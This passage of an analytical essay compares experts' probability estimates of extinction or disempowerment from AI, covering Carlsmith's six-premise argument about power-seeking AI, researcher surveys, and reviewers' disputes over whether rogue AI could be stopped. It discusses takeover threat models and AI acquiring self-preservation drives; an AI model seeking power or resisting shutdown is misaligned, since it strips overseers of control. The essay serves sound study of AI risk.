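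| MIRI, on methods | No number | Extinction | Any (implied) | **Open** | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods |
| MIRI, on policy | Above 90% | Extinction | Any (implied) | **Open** | No aggressive policy response |
| Krueger | More than 50% | Extinction | Any (implied) | **Open** | Governments don't change course |
| Amodei | 25% | **Open** ("really, really badly") | **Open** | **Open** | **Open** |
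| LeCun | Less than 0.01% | **Open** (doom) | **Open** | **Open** | **Open** |

The estimates most often omit the time window. Only two of the ten rows have one, although Hinton's 10–20% over 30 years would make a third. "None stated" is less of a problem than "open", because people who give a plain probability of extinction usually mean it to account for everything, including what governments might do.

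Some public warnings contain no probability. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) quotes Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, as believing that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Someone could say this whether they thought the chance was 1% or 90%. The same article reports Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI *will* kill everyone as a chance that it "could".

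Defining the outcome takes only a sentence. Before discussing the danger, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that by "x-risk" he means extinction caused by AI. Without that sentence, readers might have assumed something broader, since Bensinger and colleagues use the same abbreviation for "human extinction or similarly bad outcomes".

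Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation works only because extinction means everyone's death, and it requires the 0.1% to be a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk were 10% and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, the expected number would be about 800,000.

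### Which of them contradict each other

When a speaker leaves part of an estimate unspecified, the consistency test has to cover each reasonable interpretation. Two estimates contradict each other if they are incompatible under every interpretation, and are consistent if they are compatible under all of them. If the result depends on the interpretation, only the speaker can settle whether the estimates conflict.

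Irving's 50% and Turner's one in three are easy to reconcile. Someone who thinks AI would kill everyone within ten years in 33 out of 100 futures, and later in another 17, would agree with both estimates.

Irving and MIRI look further apart, at about 50% and above 90%, but MIRI's number assumes that there is no aggressive policy response. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a response and it would reduce the risk of extinction to 10%. The overall risk is then

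0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

So a person could accept both MIRI's conditional estimate and Irving's overall one, but only if they thought a strong response was reasonably likely. If the chance of no response were above about 56%, those futures alone would bring the overall risk above 50%.

Irving himself probably doesn't hold both views. In June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the leading companies have roughly the same plan: train a good character into the AI, have AI systems help supervise each other, and monitor them closely for bad behavior. He said this could work, although nobody had a strong argument that it would. Bensinger and colleagues consider the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade "extraordinarily low". Irving and Bensinger's group therefore seem to disagree about how good the companies' methods are, but comparing 50% with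 90% doesn't measure that disagreement.

Turner's one in three and Hinton's 10% do contradict each other. Both give the chance that AI kills everyone within a set period. Turner's period ends in October 2036, while Hinton's runs into the 2040s and includes all of Turner's remaining years. If AI kills everyone by 2036, everyone will also be dead by the 2040s, so Hinton's number should be at least as high as Turner's. It is less than a third of Turner's, and rounding can't explain a difference that large.

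Hinton's and Turner's statements contradict each other, but the two men may disagree less than that suggests. Hinton gave his figure at least a year before Turner did, and he may have become more worried since. He also presented it as what he would tell governments, which might be more cautious than what he believes.

That makes it natural to ask whether Hinton contradicts himself. His 10% over 20 years fits well with his 10–20% over 30 years, because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% in 20 years gives about 15% in 30. But nobody can judge how the 10% relates to his "more than 50%" without knowing what he meant by the existential threat:

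- If he meant extinction within 20 years, the two numbers are incompatible.
- If he meant any existential catastrophe at any time, they are compatible. AI might wipe out humanity within 20 years in 10 of 100 futures, wipe it out later in 15, and keep the survivors permanently powerless in 27, which makes 52.
- He might also have been describing the same event on two different bases. People sometimes have one number that comes from their own reasoning and a second that gives some weight to colleagues who are less worried. The word "actually" in the April 2024 remark suggests that the higher number was his own impression.

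If the last reading is right, a list that gives only one of the numbers as Hinton's p(doom) quotes him accurately but leaves out part of his view.

Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" very probably conflicts with Irving's 50% chance that everyone dies because of AI. Amodei's outcome is vague, but it surely includes everyone dying because of AI, so his number should be the higher one for anyone who accepts both estimates, and it is only half of Irving's. The two could be reconciled only if Amodei had a much shorter period in mind than Irving, and nothing in his phrase suggests that.

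Irving told Reed that he and Amodei had already disagreed at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei thought that a model trained to behave well would still behave well after developers made it larger. Irving expects an abrupt change when AI becomes more intelligent than the people supervising it, and all the current evidence comes from before that point.

Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind language model from around 2022. His team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at not saying anything racist. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems on request, because the restraint hadn't carried over to the new task. Irving thinks better models may generalize better, but that nobody should rely on this as much as the companies do. The example shows what the two men disagree about,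 which isn't clear from the 25% and 50% estimates alone, but one case from a much weaker model doesn't show that he is right about superintelligence.

LeCun's estimate comes without a definition of doom or a time period, but it is so far from Turner's that the two conflict on any reasonable reading. Every definition of doom includes the death of all humans, and Turner's estimate of a third is more than 3,000 times LeCun's 0.01%. Even if LeCun meant the risk for a single year, Turner's estimate spread evenly over ten years would be about 4% a year, or 400 times as much.

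### Equal numbers, different beliefs

Assuming that equal numbers describe the same belief is the opposite mistake, as Turner's two statements show. He gave a one in three chance of an AI takeover at any time, and the same chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. Unless people ordered an AI to kill everyone, killing humanity would also be a takeover. If we set that exception aside and treat both numbers as exact, there is no chance of a takeover that comes after the ten years or leaves survivors.

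Turner presumably doesn't believe that. Rounding explains only a little of it, because even with 36% for takeover and 30% for death within ten years, five out of six takeovers would have to kill everyone by 2036. He may have changed his mind between September and October, but it seems more likely that he uses one rough number for disaster for both events, which told his audience less than two separate estimates would have.

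Estimates from different people can also look alike but measure different things. Irving's "about 50%" sounds like Paul Christiano's coin flip, but Christiano was estimating the chance of a takeover within three years if development continues at full speed, whether or not anyone dies, while Irving set no deadline.

Stating the event exactly isn't always enough either. One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom) is that people with the same number may have very different models of how the world works. Nadia gives humans a 90% chance of surviving until 2050. Suppose another forecaster, Omar, also says 90%, for the same outcome, scope, window and condition. He expects governments to ban superintelligence, so nobody builds it in 80 of his 100 futures. In the other 20, somebody does, and in 10 of those everyone dies.

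Nadia and Omar seem to agree completely, because both give an estimate of 90%. But if they learned that superintelligence was certain to be built, Nadia's estimate would fall only to 88% (75 out of 85), while Omar's would fall to 50%.

Since 2008, Yudkowsky has also advised against using a non-numerical process to produce what looks like a numerical probability. He describes his own sense of the danger as very rough and thinks forcing it into a percentage could distort his thinking. He also objects that most people have no training in giving accurate probabilities. He compares p(doom) to a star sign, something people exchange at parties to show what type of person they are.

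These are good reasons to distrust the second digit of anyone's estimate, but weaker reasons to give no numbers at all, because vague words can hide contradictions. If Turner and Hinton had both said only that extinction was "a serious possibility", nobody could have told that their statements conflict. MIRI's own "upward of 90%" is also a number, though it depends on what governments do, which is the form Yudkowsky prefers.

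Yudkowsky prefers to ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, but the terms of that question also need defining. A policy could be a law in one country, a treaty, or a decision by a few companies. Several measures might be sufficient only in combination. People also have to decide how low the risk must be before a policy counts as having prevented extinction, so the question still involves a probability. One person might accept a risk of 10%, while another might insist on 0.1%.

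Still, the answers to the question differ in ways the percentages don't show. Bensinger and colleagues want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. According to EconoTimes, Turner proposes slowing the largest training runs at the leading companies to give safety researchers more time, while smaller labs and businesses continue as before. Irving wants a pause now.

In the interview with Reed, Irving described three levels of government action. Any government could improve its defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons without waiting for others. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months shortly before developers train a very dangerous model, and move resources from capabilities to safety. During the pause, developers might accept safer methods that ran two to ten times more slowly. The most ambitious option is a treaty for a longer slowdown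 across several countries. He thought agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to slow development.

A policy preference also depends on the policy's downsides, however, so it isn't a pure measure of risk. Irving is fairly relaxed about the downsides of a pause. He thinks people have only begun to learn how to use existing AI, so the economy would keep benefiting from it for years even if all training of new models stopped. But he also expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for aging within years or decades. Someone could share his 50% estimate and still reasonably oppose a pause if they gave more weight to the people who would die waiting for those cures, or if they expected the pause to collapse within months.

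## How much disagreement remains when the question is the same

If differing definitions explained most of the spread in published estimates, people who answered the same question would give similar numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, ran a rough test of this in 2021. Its employee Joe Carlsmith had broken an argument for existential risk from AI into steps, and the organization asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities on each step.

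### One event in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI that seeks power in ways nobody intended. He split this event into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The first premise concerns AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that makes plans with a good understanding of what power would let it do.

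*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviewers' answers and, added later, those of 21 superforecasters. The table gives the lowest and highest answers from the ten reviewers who largely kept to Carlsmith's six steps.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
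| 1. People can build this kind of AI by 2070, at a feasible cost | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. A version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than a flawed one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 95% | 25% |
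| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of the probabilities he gave to six premises. He regarded it as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

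Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, merged several premises and gave the highest, above 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's. Without the two highest and two lowest estimates, the range is still 0.4% to 30%, a factor of 75. All the reviewers were estimating the same outcome by the same date, so differences in the question can't explain much of this disagreement.

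Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so the range doesn't show how common each view is. Two of the reviews also appeared later than the rest, in 2022 and 2023. The question itself left some room for interpretation. Carlsmith said his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, and he invited readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe.

### Which premises drive the range

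Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, are useful to compare because neither gave an extreme answer to any premise. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to a 44% chance of disaster and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a difference of about 108 times. They differ most on the third premise, where Kokotajlo said 75% and Garfinkel 15%, a factor of 5. The fifth premise contributes a factor of 3.2, the first 2.6, and the other three 1.8, 1.3 and 1.1. Each of these would seem like an ordinary difference of opinion, but they multiply to produce the large gap in the final estimates.

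Leaving out the sixth premise, which depends most on what people count as a catastrophe, reduces the gap only from 108-fold to 82-fold.

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build this kind of AI. His overall estimate is very low mainly because he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other answers, his overall estimate would have been 0.7%.

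The reviewers disagree most about how hard alignment is and about whether people could stop AI systems that were already causing serious damage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's review illustrates the second dispute, because he gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises two, three and four. His overall estimate was 0.5%, about a tenth of Carlsmith's. The largest part of that difference comes from his lower estimate, 25%, of the chance that the technology would arrive by 2070, and the rest comes from the last two premises.

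Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that competition keeps dangerous agents in check. He wrote that China and Amazon are powerful and don't share everyone's goals, but other countries and institutions restrain them. A rogue AI would likewise face many other AI systems, and governments could cut off its supply of computer chips or bomb its data centers. He added that societies tend to be too cautious about new technology, citing regulators who suspended a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

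Carlsmith replied that humans compete fiercely and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group. Competition between AI systems would protect people only if people had AI on their side that could keep up. He also pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips.

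They disagreed about the sixth premise as well. Aschenbrenner thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, so the AI systems that did take over would mostly have goals that were only slightly wrong. He compared the result to a victory for a political party you dislike. Carlsmith expected that in most futures where AI took over, people would want to stop it but be unable to. Part of this disagreement is about what is valuable, which no forecast could settle.

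The superforecasters, who answered in 2023, sided with Aschenbrenner on both of these premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and a 0.5% chance for the last three, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would build power-seeking AI, but far less likely that it would end in catastrophe. Carlsmith read their arguments and said they hadn't changed his view much. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI disagreements also still disagreed widely after weeks of debate.

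Two reviewers reached the same overall estimate, 2%, despite disagreeing sharply about the first premise, that this kind of AI will become feasible by 2070. The philosopher David Wallace gave that premise only 10%, while an anonymous software engineer gave it 90%. If the premise turned out to be true, the engineer's estimate would rise only to 2.5%, and Carlsmith's would be 8%. Wallace's would rise to about 16%, using Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise, which Wallace left blank. Wallace's overall estimate is lower than Carlsmith's because he doubts the technology will be feasible by 2070, though he seems more worried about the technology itself.

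### Whether multiplying biases the answer

Some readers thought that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps was producing low numbers. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which seemed to him far too confident. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every step they add lowers the product. Ten unimportant steps at 99% each would lower an estimate of 100% to about 90%.

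Soares thought the argument should run in the other direction, treating survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. Suppose survival requires three successes, each 80% likely given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 51%, and the chance of disaster is 49%. Two people can feel cautious at every step and still reach very different estimates if one multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for disaster and the other multiplies those needed for survival.

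For at least two reviewers, the product of their probabilities didn't match their overall judgment. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that his product of 0.4% surprised him and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's product was 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%. If we use 2% and 65% instead of the products, the gap between the two reviewers falls from 108-fold to about 33-fold.

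The method matters, but a large disagreement remains after accounting for it. Replying to another critic of the method, Carlsmith wrote that he expected people who rejected his conclusion to reject his premises too. He was right about Kokotajlo, whose answers to the premises raise the estimate from 5% to 44%, while the method raises it only from 44% to 65%. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises and again got 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he chose the new probabilities to be consistent with the old ones.

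### One survey, three wordings

The reviewers show what happens when the question stays the same and the people differ. A large survey of AI researchers did nearly the reverse. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those they contacted took part. The survey assigned questions at random, and nobody saw more than one of these three:

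| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second event is narrower than the first because it leaves out disasters that people cause with AI they control. Anyone who answered both questions consistently would therefore give the second event a probability no higher than the first.

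If each member of a group gives a second answer no higher than their first, the group's mean and median can't rise either. Different people saw the second question, but random assignment makes large groups alike apart from chance. Yet the mean and median answers were both higher for the narrower event.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published spread of answers, is about 1.2 points. Random assignment alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

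A plausible cause is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people sometimes rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer event that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. The survey didn't test this explanation.

The doubled median makes the effect of the wording look bigger than it was. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51% across the three wordings.

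The result limits what anyone can calculate from surveys. Dividing 19.4% by 16.2% can't give the share of AI risk that comes from loss of control, because the answer is 120%. Dividing 14.4% by 16.2% suggests that 89% of the risk falls within the next 100 years, but respondents may also have paid little attention to the deadline. Grey and Segerie printed the 14.4% beside individual researchers' p(doom) values, although it covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. It is also a mean pulled up by a minority of high answers, and the median answer to that question was 5%.

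A second mismatch comes from a survey question that asked respondents to assume someone eventually builds AI better and cheaper than humans at every task, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9%. That is well below the means in the table, even though assuming such AI gets built should raise the estimated risk if most of the danger comes from it. Some respondents may not have counted disempowerment as extremely bad, and having to leave room for good outcomes may also have lowered their answers.

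Answers about dates were even more sensitive to how the question was framed. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Most of the variation in this survey is among AI researchers who answered the same question. Within each of the three groups, everyone read the same sentence, and the standard deviation of their answers was 22 to 26 percentage points. The group means differed by at most 5 points. The published means and standard deviations imply that the choice of wording accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in the answers. Definitions could matter more in other settings, because the three sentences were fairly similar and people may have understood the same one differently.

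The choice of respondents can matter more. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the AI researchers' median for a very similar event. Attendees were probably worried already, and more than two years of AI progress had passed between the surveys.

Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon".

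### Percentages and odds

How people write down an answer can affect it far more than how the event is worded, at least when the probability is small. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment, part of the 2022 forecasting tournament project, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who saw example odds for very rare events gave estimates lower by a factor of almost a million than those who didn't, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

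The percentage scale may cause part of this disagreement. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely might write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Seeing examples of very small odds, such as those of dying in a plane crash, reminds people that 1 in 100 is quite a high risk.

Grace and colleagues thought AI researchers might be less sensitive to such examples, since they work with numbers. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher estimates, which made a drop to 1 in millions seem less likely. Nobody has published the same experiment on AI researchers, so this remains a guess.

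Ratios between tiny probabilities from different surveys therefore deserve little weight, and even within a single survey they can exaggerate a disagreement. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, but half of the superforecasters gave estimates of 0.4% or less. Whether the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion is serious depends on the decision, and it would change few decisions about AI.

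This can't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, who both gave percentages on the same form. Their disagreement is also large on any scale, since one of them thought catastrophe more likely than not.

### Tools and agents

If neither definitions nor formats account for most of the spread, experts may picture advanced AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such differences by surveying 111 people, mostly academics, with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The survey gave everyone the same definition of AGI, which was AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

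Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These beliefs correspond closely to Carlsmith's premises. Someone who thinks AI will have no goals has a reason to reject the second or third, and someone who thinks people can always switch it off has a reason to reject the fifth.

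The camps overlap, however. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These respondents may think the danger is real but smaller than the most alarmed people claim.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

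There is little evidence that knowing more about AI safety makes people more concerned. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, so their concern may come first. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek similar things such as resources and survival, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which would account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

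The reading passages directly tested whether exposure to warnings about AI changes minds. Some participants read warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Aschenbrenner, by then a prominent voice on the dangers of AI. Others read a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages' effects. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but the result doesn't support the idea that more information would bring the camps together.

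About 10% of the people Field emailed responded. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Despite its title, the paper reports levels of agreement rather than probabilities, so we can't tell how much higher the p(doom) of someone in the "agent" camp would be.

### When matching the question reveals a disagreement

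Careful definitions can also reveal a disagreement that is hard to see in the headline numbers. Vitalik Buterin puts the chance of doom at 12%, while Paul Christiano puts the chance of irreversible damage at 46%. Early mass death accounts for at most 11 of the 34 percentage points between them. The other 23 or more come from futures that are ruined even though most people survive the early years. Christiano gave those futures a 26% chance, and Buterin gave them at most 3%.

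The two men differ by about a factor of two on early mass death and by a factor of almost nine or more on the other futures. The split is approximate, but it suggests they would learn more by discussing what happens to survivors than by debating how AI might kill people.

Matching the question can also narrow a gap without closing it, as it did for the reader whose estimate of 80–90% was still at least 34 points above Christiano's.

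### Whether the probabilities have any stable value

One objection to all these comparisons is that the numbers aren't stable enough to compare. Some skeptics refuse to estimate the risk at all because they think no evidence could support a particular figure. Others give estimates but report that their own numbers vary widely. Carlsmith said that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ran from about 1% to 40%. Christiano has described similar swings. If one person's estimate can vary by a factor of ten, a tenfold difference between two people may not reflect a real disagreement.

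One reply is that a vague belief can still rule things out. The questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers defined a probability by a choice between bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the event happens. A person might be unable to choose between a bet on AI catastrophe and a bet that a 20-sided die lands on 1, but easily choose between the catastrophe bet and a bet on a coin toss. The choice has to be imaginary, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. It still gives the number a meaning, though a range would express a vague belief better than a single number.

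The survey also counts against the strongest form of the objection, that answers are pure noise. If they were, the narrower wording wouldn't have produced the higher mean in both 2022 and 2023. The mean for the first wording was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the medians for the two repeated wordings didn't change. Groups of AI researchers evidently give stable answers to the same question, even if individual members would not. This stability isn't evidence of accuracy, because it might reflect only a shared habit of writing 5% or 10% for a danger that seems small but not negligible.

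We can use this instability to judge which disagreements between individuals to take seriously. Four of the twelve reviewers gave overall estimates between 1% and 10%, the range within which Carlsmith's own estimate varies with his mood. Their totals are not good evidence that they disagree with him about the overall probability, although their answers to single premises may be. Six gave estimates below 1% or above 40%, outside even his wider range. A change of mood is very unlikely to explain the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and Thorstad's or Soares's.
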